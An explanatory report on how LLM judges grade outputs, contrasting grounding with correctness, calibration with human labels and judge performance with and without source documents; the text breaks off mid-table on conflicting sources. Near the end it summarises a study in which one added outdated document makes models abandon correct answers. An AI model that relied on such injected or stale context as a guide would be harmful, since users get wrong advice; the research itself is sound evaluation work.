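# Human-verified ground truth for LLM judges: when observed context is enough and when labelled correct answers are needed

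## What does an LLM judge compare an answer with?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade the output of another system, usually another language model. Companies use judges to test chatbots and agents before release and to monitor them afterwards, and researchers use them to score benchmarks. Judges are attractive because they can grade many more outputs than people can, although people grade with more nuance. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a price of about $12 for 1,000 judgments by GPT-6, the most expensive judge tested. The output being judged may be an answer, a classification or an action, such as a call to a refund tool. This report uses "decision" for all of these.

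Depending on the set-up, an LLM judge compares an output with the documents and instructions the evaluated system worked from, a correct answer that someone has supplied, a rival output, or only what the judge learned in training. The same verdict, such as "pass", means something different in each case.

### From word overlap to judges

Before LLM judges, automatic grading mostly measured overlap with a human-written text. BLEU, from 2002, counts the short word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one, and ROUGE is a family of similar measures. Both need a human text for every item and give lower scores to good answers that use different words.

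In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues considered such measures ineffective for open-ended questions and tried GPT-4 as the grader instead. Its preferences matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. They described three arrangements: the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution in the prompt. So from 2023 the reference text became optional. However, the human votes in that study recorded which answer people preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

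### What goes in and what comes out

A judge's prompt usually contains the question, the output to grade, some instructions and a reply format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template, with instructions to act as an expert evaluator, reason first and then give an integer rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The only inputs are the question and the response, so the judge has to assess accuracy using what it learned in training.

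Verdicts come in a few forms:

- Pass or fail. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had their judges reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".
- A score on a scale, as in the template above.
- A preference between two outputs. This tells a team which output is better and leaves open whether either is right.

Some judges also return a probability for each label, which Li and colleagues use to decide when to pass a case to a stronger judge.

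The judge's other inputs depend on who built the check. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) note in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that general-purpose judges get the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or reference answer, while checks built for document-based assistants also get the retrieved passages. Standard templates have no slot for the system prompt, the policy the system had to follow or the tools it called. All of that material is observed context, meaning anything that the output had to respect and that the judge can be shown.

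Leaving out the retrieved passages can hide an error from the judge. In one case from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. The same judge flagged the reply when it was also given the passages.

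### Grounding and correctness: the return-policy example

Suppose a shop's support bot tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, but the policy document in the bot's prompt sets a limit of 30 days. The shop's current policy may differ from that document if the shop changed its terms without updating the file.

A grounding metric scores how well the observed context supports an output. Here the judge compares "60 days" with the document, and the bot fails whatever the shop's real terms are. The judge needs only the bot's answer and the document, so nobody has to know the correct answer. Many judges split the answer into claims and check each one.

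A correctness metric scores how often outputs are right. In this example, it compares the output with the policy in force when the customer asked, which the document alone cannot supply. The metric therefore needs a reference answer (an answer to the same question that someone gives the judge as correct), a human label (a person's verdict on this output), or a program that can check the output, such as a lookup in the shop's live policy database.

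The two metrics can come apart in both directions, as a second possible answer of "30 days" makes clear:

| Bot's answer | Grounding (document has 30 days) | Correctness if the policy in force is 30 days | Correctness if the policy in force is 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60 days" | Not supported | Incorrect | Correct |
| "30 days" | Supported | Correct | Incorrect |

The bottom right cell is the dangerous one because the bot did what its builders wanted and the customer still got wrong information. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studies this kind of error in technical standards, where an answer can accurately quote a provision that a newer document has replaced. In the paper's test, the same answer counts as correct for a question dated before the replacement and as wrong for one dated after it.

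Microsoft's guide to evaluating document-based assistants gives a different example of high grounding with low correctness. In it, a response credits Einstein with developing quantum mechanics, based on a context that mentions the two separately. This example seems doubtful because the context does not support the claim, so a strict grounding check should fail the response. The outdated returns document is a clearer example.

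Evaluation software requires different data for judging groundedness and correctness. MLflow's *Built-in LLM Judges*, part of the documentation for an open-source platform for testing AI applications, lists a groundedness judge that needs a trace (the log of what the application retrieved and did) but no ground truth, and a correctness judge that needs the reverse. Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges* lists the same requirements. Microsoft's groundedness evaluator likewise takes a response and a context.

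In MLflow's example of a correctness check, the response names SUM as the most common aggregate function in SQL, while the expected fact names COUNT. The judge decides only whether the response supports the expected fact. The person who wrote the expected fact is responsible for making sure it is true.

A metric's name is a less reliable guide to what the judge compares an answer with than the data fields the metric uses. Galileo, another evaluation vendor, offers "Correctness" for teams without reference answers and "Ground Truth Adherence" for teams that have them. It recommends the latter mainly for experiments and test suites, since live traffic rarely comes with reference answers. Microsoft's guide also lists asking a language model whether a response is factual as one way to calculate correctness. Galileo's "Correctness" and Microsoft's factuality check are not correctness metrics under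 the definition above, because the judge relies only on its own knowledge. That may be enough to check the capital of France, but it is nearly useless for checking a particular shop's current return window.

### Three jobs for human labels

People contribute to an evaluation at three points, and writers tend to call all three contributions "gold" or "ground truth". Strictly, ground truth is the verdict that an evaluator treats as true when scoring a judge or a system. The three contributions are easier to tell apart by what people write and whether the judge sees it.

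- A reference answer belongs to a question. For the shop it might read "30 days from delivery, under the terms in force on 1 March". It goes into the judge's prompt, and one reference serves every output that anyone collects for that question.
- A calibration set consists of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. Staff might read 200 logged bot answers and mark each one correct or incorrect, after which the judge grades the same 200 without access to the marks. Comparing the two columns gives the judge's error rates, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then use to correct its raw pass rate.
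- An anchor set is a fixed batch of outputs with fixed human labels that the judge grades again at intervals. Nothing in the batch changes, so a change in the verdicts beyond ordinary run-to-run noise points to a change in the judge. Zheng and colleagues already expected in 2023 that absolute scores would fluctuate if the judge model changed.

Labels in the anchor set can go out of date. If the shop changes its policy from 30 days to 60, the old label "incorrect" on the answer "60 days" is no longer right. Each anchor item therefore has to include its own policy text and date, or a change in the shop's terms will look like a change in the judge.

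Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used both reference answers and labelled outputs in *No Free Labels*, which illustrates the difference between them. They prepared correct reference answers for 200 questions, most of them newly written with experts in business and finance. Six models answered every question, and three analysts labelled each of the 1,200 responses. The judge's prompt included the reference in some conditions but never the analysts' labels, which served as ground truth for scoring the judge. The labels were not fully independent of the references, because the analysts could see the reference while grading, so an error in a reference could have spread to the labels.

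A team that confuses reference answers with labelled outputs may end up without one it needs. If it has 200 reference answers but no labelled outputs, it can't tell how well the judge applies those answers. Having 200 labelled outputs but no reference answers would let it estimate how often the judge errs, but wouldn't help the judge grade answers to new questions. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) call the labelled outputs a "golden set" and want separate labelled data for tuning a judge's threshold, because a judge tuned on the same data used to test it will look better than it is.

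### Scoring the judge on a two-by-two table

In a made-up calibration set for the support bot, staff marked 180 of the 200 answers correct and 20 incorrect. The judge then graded the same answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked correct | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| People marked incorrect | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 185 | 15 | 200 |

Five measures come out of these four counts:

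- Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of outputs on which judge and people agree: (171 + 6) / 200 = 0.885.
- Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts: 171 / 180 = 0.95.
- Specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that the judge rejects: 6 / 20 = 0.30.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity: (0.95 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.625. A coin flip scores 0.5.
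- Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa adjusts the observed agreement, 0.885, for agreement expected by chance. People marked 90% of the answers correct and the judge accepted 92.5%. If their verdicts were independent, both would say "correct" on 0.90 × 0.925 = 0.8325 of the answers and "incorrect" on 0.10 × 0.075 = 0.0075. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.84, so kappa is (0.885 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84), or about 0.28.

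So this judge is 88.5% accurate but misses 14 of the 20 wrong answers, which the shop wanted to find. A program that accepts every answer would be more accurate, at 90%, but its specificity would be 0, its balanced accuracy 0.5 and its kappa 0.

The problem is much older than language models. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, describes two observers who agree on 68% of subjects, exactly the rate expected for them by chance. Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to account for chance agreement.

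Such gaps between raw agreement and kappa are common in studies of LLM judges. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites one study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, the 2023 set of human preferences, and calculated that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. This second comparison probably overstates the effect of chance, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so much of the gap seems to come from the ties.

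A judge can agree with people on most outputs and still get a model's overall score wrong. Thakur and colleagues found judges with high percent agreement whose scores for a model were 10 to 20 points away from the human score. This happens when most of the judge's errors are in the same direction. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of outputs can score a model as much as 15 points too high if its only mistakes are accepting wrong answers.

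A weakness of kappa is that it also depends on how common correct outputs are. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 gets a kappa of 0.85 when half the outputs are correct, but only 0.25 when 99% are. The same happens with human raters. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of items but had a kappa of 0.067, because nearly every label was "correct". The paper also reports an adjusted kappa of 0.853, but that adjustment always sets chance agreement at one half for two labels, so the program that accepts everything would score 0.80 on the shop's table.

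Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa to choose a judge, because it treats both sets of labels as the work of fallible raters, whereas here one set is the truth. They prefer balanced accuracy, a rescaled form of Youden's J. In their example, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A is the better choice for comparing violation rates between models, which is their purpose. A team that pays someone to read every alarm might reasonably pick B.

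Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, with the counts behind them, leaves that choice open. The counts matter because the output of interest is usually the rarer kind, so its rate is based on few examples. The shop's specificity of 0.30 is based on 20 wrong answers, and catching one more would have raised it to 0.35.

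## How does a judge check an answer against observed context?

Most grounding metrics score an answer claim by claim. The judge needs to see the observed context to do this, and its verdicts get much worse without it.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The usual recipe comes from *Ragas* (2023), a paper on evaluating retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves passages relevant to a question and then answers from them. Its "faithfulness" metric counts an answer as faithful if the answer's claims follow from the retrieved passages. The calculation has three steps:

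1. The judge reads the question and the answer, and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements.
2. The judge reads the context and the statements, and decides for each statement whether the context supports it.
3. A program divides the number of supported statements by the number of all statements.

The prompt reproduced in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) also has the judge write a brief explanation before each yes or no. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) still uses the same two judging steps and the same ratio.

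Suppose the policy document for the shop's support bot contains two sentences: "Customers may return unworn items within 30 days of delivery. The shop refunds the original payment method within 5 working days of receiving the item." The bot tells a customer: "You can return your shoes within 60 days of delivery if you haven't worn them. We'll refund the card you paid with within 5 working days of getting them back, and return postage is free."

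| Claim in the answer | Relevant text in the document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns are open for 60 days after delivery | "within 30 days of delivery" | Not supported |
| The shoes must be unworn | "unworn items" | Supported |
| The refund goes to the card the customer used | "the original payment method" | Supported |
| The refund takes at most 5 working days | "within 5 working days of receiving the item" | Supported |
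| Return postage is free | None | Not supported |

Three of the five claims have support, so faithfulness is 3 / 5 = 0.6.

This score doesn't reflect some things a shop would care about. The document contradicts the claim about 60 days and doesn't mention postage, but both claims lower the score by the same amount. All claims have equal weight, so the bot could raise its score to 5 / 7, or 0.71, by adding two accurate sentences about something else in the policy. The score also depends on how the judge splits the answer into claims. If the judge keeps the two refund claims together as one, the score for the same answer falls to 2 / 4, or 0.5. Omissions don't lower the score, so a bot that replies only "The shoes must be unworn" scores 1.0 without telling the customer how long they have.

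A judge can't score faithfulness without context to check the claims against. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a set of AI research tools for small groups, compares models that answer from memory with models that retrieve documents. The models answering from memory got between 34% and 41% of the questions right, but had no faithfulness score because they retrieved no documents.

In the same evaluation, two models had faithfulness scores of 0.290 and 0.282 with ordinary retrieval. The scores rose to 0.627 and 0.540 when the models could choose which passages to read and could reread them. The judge checked each answer against whatever that run had retrieved, so some of the rise could come from having more text available to support a claim. Comparing two systems on faithfulness is therefore safest when both work from the same documents.

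### FACTS Grounding: one verdict for the whole answer

FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark from Google, uses a stricter rule. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its current version, which is part of a wider set of factuality tests. People wrote the prompts, each of which has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law, but the writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge or mathematics.

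A response fails if any claim that needs support lacks it, so the bot's answer above would get 0 instead of 0.6. Longer answers have more chances to fail. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims would pass 77% of the time and one with 20 claims would pass 36% of the time. A FACTS score therefore can't be compared with an average faithfulness score.

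Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each give a verdict on the whole response, and the benchmark averages their pass rates. The judges also decide whether the response addresses the request, so a model can't pass by saying very little. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and the model replies only that the company faced challenges, the reply fails even though the document supports it.

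In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Kaggle, a data-science platform, runs the tests and keeps some prompts private, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

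These scores are lower than the top score of 83.6% on the first version, which Google DeepMind (2024) released a year earlier. Both versions use the same prompts, but the judges and their instructions changed, so the drop probably reflects stricter judging rather than worse models. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, uses a third panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its result isn't comparable with the public leaderboard either.

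How good are the judges? Cheng and colleagues compared candidates with human ratings of 320 responses. They chose by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of true cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over grounded and ungrounded responses. The chosen judges scored about 65 out of 100. Working back from the published precision and recall gives the counts behind that figure:

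| Judge | Grounded responses accepted (of 252) | Ungrounded responses rejected (of 68) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current) | 210 | 33 | 76% |
| GPT-5 (current) | 183 | 46 | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 249 | 10 | 81% |

The old judge is the most accurate of the three but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Accuracy is misleading here, as it was in the shop's calibration set, because a program that accepts everything would be 79% accurate. The current judges are better at finding errors but still not very good. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted more than half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

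On these 320 responses, people passed 79% and the two current judges passed 70% on average, so the judges' combined score would have been about 8 points too low. The error could have a different size or direction for a model that makes more mistakes. Both judges are among the top three models on the grounding leaderboard. Cheng and colleagues use two judges because models tend to favour their own output, but averaging reduces that bias without removing it. Small gaps between models on this leaderboard don't seem worth much attention.

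### Taking the source away from the judge

FACTS always gives its judges the document, so its results can't show how much the document contributes. Kumar and colleagues measured this by having a judge assess the same outputs with and without the source, keeping the model, instructions and sampling settings fixed. Even without the source, the judge had a list of the kinds of error to look for, so it was a fairly strong version of a judge that sees only the answer.

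They used three commercial judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The dearest, Opus, costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini. The main comparisons come from three public datasets that people had already annotated:

- LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets of claims. Each claim has a source document and a human label for whether the document supports it.
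- RAGTruth contains answers from RAG systems, in which annotators marked the erroneous passages.
- FRANK contains news summaries with a label for each sentence.

| Dataset and sample | Judges | Measure | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, 1,100 claims | All three | Balanced accuracy | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| RAGTruth, 300 answers | All three | F1 | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
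| FRANK, 632 sentences | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Balanced accuracy | 0.565 | 0.769 |

The LLM-AggreFact result is the most convincing because the judge's verdict can be compared directly with the human label. Without the document, all three judges were only a little better than a coin flip. Opus, the most expensive, did best at 0.587, while Gemini, the cheapest, reached 0.795 with the document. The document helped in all 11 datasets, and false alarms (correct material that the judge flags as wrong) fell from 43% to 15% of supported claims.

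On RAGTruth, the judges had to quote the erroneous text, and a program compared their quotes with the annotators' marks character by character. Opus without the source again did worse than Gemini with it, at 0.217 against 0.336. In answers that contained no errors, the judges flagged 73–80% of the text without the source and still flagged 25–57% with it. Showing the judge the user's question as well as the answer changed F1 by less than 0.02, so not knowing the question doesn't fully explain the gap.

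On FRANK, giving the judge the article helped only by reducing false alarms. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. Measuring only the share of errors found would therefore suggest that the article made the judge worse.

A larger RAGTruth comparison gives a more striking but less reliable result. In 400 answers with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 366 errors without the source and 514 with it. The judge described the errors in its own words, and a small language model decided whether each description matched a marked error. Under a stricter method, which gave credit for quoting text that overlapped a marked error, the judge found 95% of errors without the source and 92% with it. This is hardly a fair test either, because a judge can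 get credit by quoting most of the answer without locating the error.

Nobody checked the matching decisions by hand, but Kumar and colleagues had another model repeat a sample of them. On RAGTruth, it agreed with 92% of the decisions for the judge without the source and 96% for the judge with it. On FRANK, it was stricter by about 20 percentage points in both conditions. The FRANK figures in the table depend on this kind of matching, but the LLM-AggreFact figures and the RAGTruth F1 scores don't.

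There are also broader reasons for caution. The paper is recent, and its authors all work at one company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs, but stored them in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify the timing. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the quantitative predictions from the paper's theory failed. The predictions about the three judges on LLM-AggreFact held, and the main finding there doesn't depend on the theory.

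### Why a stronger judge does not close the gap

A judge can't tell two cases apart if its input is the same in both. Suppose the shop's bot answers "30 days". The right grounding verdict is "supported" if the policy document sets a limit of 30 days, and "not supported" if it sets a limit of 60. A judge that sees only the answer gets identical input in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts.

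A judge without the document can still use its training to estimate whether the document supports the answer. Let *p* be the probability that it does, given the judge's input and training. The judge's best strategy is to accept the answer when *p* is above one half and reject it otherwise, which makes it right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). If 70% of comparable shops have a 30-day limit, accepting "30 days" is right 70% of the time. A more capable judge may estimate the 70% more precisely, but it can't determine which document this bot had. If the judge is shown the document, it can read the limit directly.

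The data-processing inequality in information theory is a general form of this point. Under it, processing an input can't add information about something beyond what the input already contains. Kumar and colleagues combine this with an argument by W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and organisms), that a regulator which senses only errors can never be perfect.

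We can't infer from this argument how badly a judge must do without the source. Kumar and colleagues accept that their narrow range of 0.565–0.587 shows a plateau across three judges, not a hard limit. Capability did help on one measure. When the small language model did the matching on RAGTruth, Opus found 79% of the errors without the source, against 61% for each of the cheaper judges. With the source, Gemini found 92%. A stronger future judge might narrow the gap further on public knowledge, but it would have much less room to do so on a private returns policy.

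Two other results fit the explanation. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the output. Giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by an average of 21 percentage points when all of the evidence was outside the output, and lowered it by 10 points when all of it was inside. The correlation between this change and how much of the evidence lay outside was 0.65, or 0.58 without two translation datasets in which the source made the judge worse. When they added a program that looks for contradictions within an answer, the judge without the source found 30% of the errors instead of 65%, because answers that contradict their source are usually consistent with themselves.

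Giving a judge the question without the source can make it flag more correct answers than if it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues tested this on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with made-up ones. The judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, 54% when it also saw the question, and 15% when it had the supporting knowledge. The question may prompt the judge to think of its own answer and reject anything different, but this is only a guess because the prompts also differed in wording.

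### How much of the source, and in what form?

Long documents are expensive to process, and most of a policy manual is irrelevant to any one answer. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried giving the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11% of the source. They tested this on 166 answers from the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The judge also received the question and a list of requirements defining what counts as an error.

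| What the judge saw | Share of errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 0.927 | 3.36 |
| Closest sentences only (11% of the source) | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| Whole source in numbered sentences, with a citation for every complaint | 0.922 | 2.88 |

The short version kept 98% of the judge's ability to find errors (0.908 versus 0.927), but it raised false alarms by about a tenth and so failed the preset test. Removing the short version's sentences from the full source nearly tripled the false alarms, so the sentences near a claim evidently matter most.

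These averages may hide a weakness of excerpts. When an assistant replies that its documents don't contain the answer, as in the case of the second-floor extension, the judge can confirm this only by knowing what is in all of them. A three-sentence excerpt can only disprove the reply, and only if it happens to include the supposedly missing price. An excerpt may also leave out exceptions that appear elsewhere in a policy. A sensible design might use the excerpt for ordinary claims and the full text for claims that something is absent, although Kumar and colleagues didn't test that.

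When the judge had to cite the number of a source sentence for every complaint, false alarms fell by 14%, short of the hoped-for 25%, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. Citations also help a person reviewing the complaints, who can go straight to the sentence in question.

The list of requirements made a larger difference to false alarms, removing an average of 3.59 per error-free answer across all the combinations of inputs tried with the language-model judge. The source accounted for the whole gain in errors found. For the shop, this suggests giving the judge both the policy and a definition of what counts as an unsupported claim.

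Showing the judge the wrong source is a worse mistake than showing it too much. In a separate RAGTruth test, the authors swapped the true source for one of similar length that belonged to another question:

- Without any source, the judge found 61% of the errors and raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer.
- With the wrong source, it found 76% and raised 20.9.
- With the true source, it found 92% and raised 7.5.

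The wrong source seems to help the judge find errors only because the judge flagged more of everything, including some real errors by chance. In practice, a judge could get the wrong source if a logging fault attached one customer's documents to another customer's conversation. The false-alarm rate would jump, and a team might blame the bot.

Extra material did less damage as long as the true source was present. With ten irrelevant documents added, the judge still found 87% of the errors. A team that isn't sure which passages the bot used is probably better off giving the judge all the candidates than guessing at one. Adding a reference answer alongside the source can help or harm, depending on the task.

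### Where the source helps little

Supplying context didn't clearly help on every task. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's dialogues when the judge was given the background knowledge, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on its summaries of longer documents when the judge was given the document. Both gains were small enough to be noise, and the authors had predicted much larger ones.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't use the source at that length. Length may not be the whole explanation, because giving the judge only the most relevant sentences didn't help, with balanced accuracy going from 0.692 to 0.680. When they asked the judge to restate the document before giving its verdict, the restatements were mostly faithful, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665. For long summaries, putting the document in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will use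 it well, so a team should compare some of the verdicts with human labels before relying on them.

Seeing the source clearly hurt the judge's performance only in translation. For translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it could see the English original. The authors think the original drew the judge's attention towards meaning and away from other mistakes in a language it reads less well. They tested this with only one family of judges.

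### Entailment models as a cheaper checker

An entailment model can replace the judge in the second step of the claim-by-claim recipe. It is a classifier, much smaller than a large language model, that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. Given the context "Customers may return unworn items within 30 days of delivery" and the claim "Returns are open for 60 days", it should report that the claim doesn't follow.

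Kumar and colleagues tested one called DeBERTa. Used on its own to compare claims with source sentences, it found only 64% of the marked errors in RAGTruth. It also gave high scores to claims that contained a made-up detail. Their median score was 0.986 out of 1, against 0.995 for claims without errors, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between them.

Running the model many times and combining its outputs in a graph improved the results a lot. The graph links each claim to the requirements and to evidence that supports or conflicts with it, and a program looks for patterns that indicate an error. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this system found 92.7% of the errors, while the language-model judge that was given the source found 91.5%. The system raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with the judge's 7.5. It did better than the judge on text written from structured data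 but worse on question answering.

The same system failed on summaries. On 200 pairs from HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the summaries with made-up content but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. A good summary rephrases and condenses its source, and the entailment model treated rephrased statements as unsupported. A checker that rejects paraphrase might also wrongly flag the shop's bot for writing "the card you paid with" where the policy has "the original payment method".

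This may be a fault of the particular model more than of the approach. On LLM-AggreFact, the graph reached a balanced accuracy of 0.621, while MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, has a published score of 0.750. MiniCheck's score is close to those of the three language-model judges, which reached 0.775–0.795 with the source, although they were tested on a sample of 1,100 claims and MiniCheck on the full test sets. A team with a lot of traffic could reasonably try a specialised checker first, provided it tests the checker on correct answers worded differently from the source.

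## When is an answer that fits its context still wrong?

Like the shop's support bot, real systems can repeat their sources exactly and still be wrong, or be right without their support.

The table below shows real examples of both kinds of wrong answer from AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search results. These examples come from *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 Miami Herald article that first appeared in The New York Times. The correct but unsupported answer comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and the supported correct answer is made up for comparison.

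| Combination | Context | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and correct | The Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma | Yo-Yo Ma is a member |
| Supported but incorrect | A journalist's blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating contest that he had invented | The journalist won the contest |
| Unsupported but correct | Pages that name a film's actresses but not their television roles | The right role for one of them in a sitcom |
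| Unsupported and incorrect | The Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma | There is no record of his induction |

Correctness usually concerns only the question asked, while grounding covers every claim in the answer. *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about company documents, therefore treats an answer with the expected value and an invented detail as correct but unfaithful. An agent that refuses to answer and truthfully reports a lack of evidence is faithful, but it gets no credit for correctness if the question was answerable, so it makes sense to count refusals separately.

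### Why a supported answer can be wrong

The shop's support bot could give a wrong but fully supported answer for any of these reasons:

| Cause | Example | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage | A customer asks about headphones, and the bot retrieves the 30-day limit for clothes instead of the 14-day limit for electronics | The question, if the passage makes clear that it covers clothes |
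| Outdated source | The document has a 30-day limit that the shop has since replaced | The current terms, or the date on which the old ones ended |
| False source | Someone typed 30 days when the limit was always 14 | A check outside the documents |
| Conflicting sources | One page has 30 days and another has 60 | Both pages reveal the conflict, but usually not which is right |
| Missing information | The page has a 30-day limit, but an exception for sale items is on another page | The other page |

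Only the wrong passage and the conflict are sometimes visible in what the judge already has.

Some evaluation tools make a wrong passage harder to notice. In *Pop Quiz*, Craig describes a made-up case on Amazon's Bedrock service where faithfulness is 0.95 although 8 of 50 answers are wrong. Bedrock also has a correctness metric, but without reference answers from the team, it compares the answers with the same retrieved passages, so the eight wrong answers can pass both checks.

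### Outdated and false sources

In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies. A legal assistant that retrieves an older guide can describe the doctrine exactly as the guide does and still mislead its user. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then added one document that supported the outdated answer.

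Even without being told to trust the document, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. These figures come from only about 50 questions per model, but newer models have the problem too. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given an outdated document. Builders of support bots routinely tell them to follow the documents because this improves grounding, but it also makes wrong answers more likely when the documents are old.

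A date on the document didn't help much. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document fixed and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, and the models mostly failed to adjust. If the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format. These models were answering questions, not grading answers, but a judge would probably benefit from the same information. For the shop, that means recording the date each policy ends as well as the date it was written.

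Outdated pages seem to reduce accuracy less when the right page is also present. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly from the right pages alone and 64.6% when outdated pages accompanied them. With a mixture of naturally occurring distracting pages, its accuracy fell to 55.6%.

An answer can be faithful to a source that was never true. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum thread. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test that gives a model the same question with right, missing, wrong or competing context. On questions the models could answer correctly from memory, wrong context reduced the share of correct answers to 8% for a Qwen model and 12% for a Llama model.

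Ignoring the documents isn't a good general solution, because the Qwen model's memory was wrong about as often as it was right. Pham Van and Tran show that the best policy depends on π, the share of contexts that are right. A system that treats every context in the same way has an expected score of

π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts).

Suppose the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a system that follows its documents scores 70 on right contexts and −65 on wrong ones. These numbers are within the ranges reported for Qwen. The system's overall score is 56.5 if 90% of contexts are right, but only 2.5 if half are. The share of right contexts can't be determined from the documents alone, so someone has to check a sample of them against the facts.

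### Sources that conflict

Google's AI Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the three pages it linked to, a Wikipedia page, gave both years, so a claim-by-claim grounding check could find support for either answer.

The right response to a conflict depends on its cause. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, use a classification and a set of 458 expert-labelled search queries from Cattan and colleagues (2025). In 161 of the queries, the sources agreed. The others fell into four groups:

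| Cause of the conflict | Queries | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several valid answers | 115 | Combine them |
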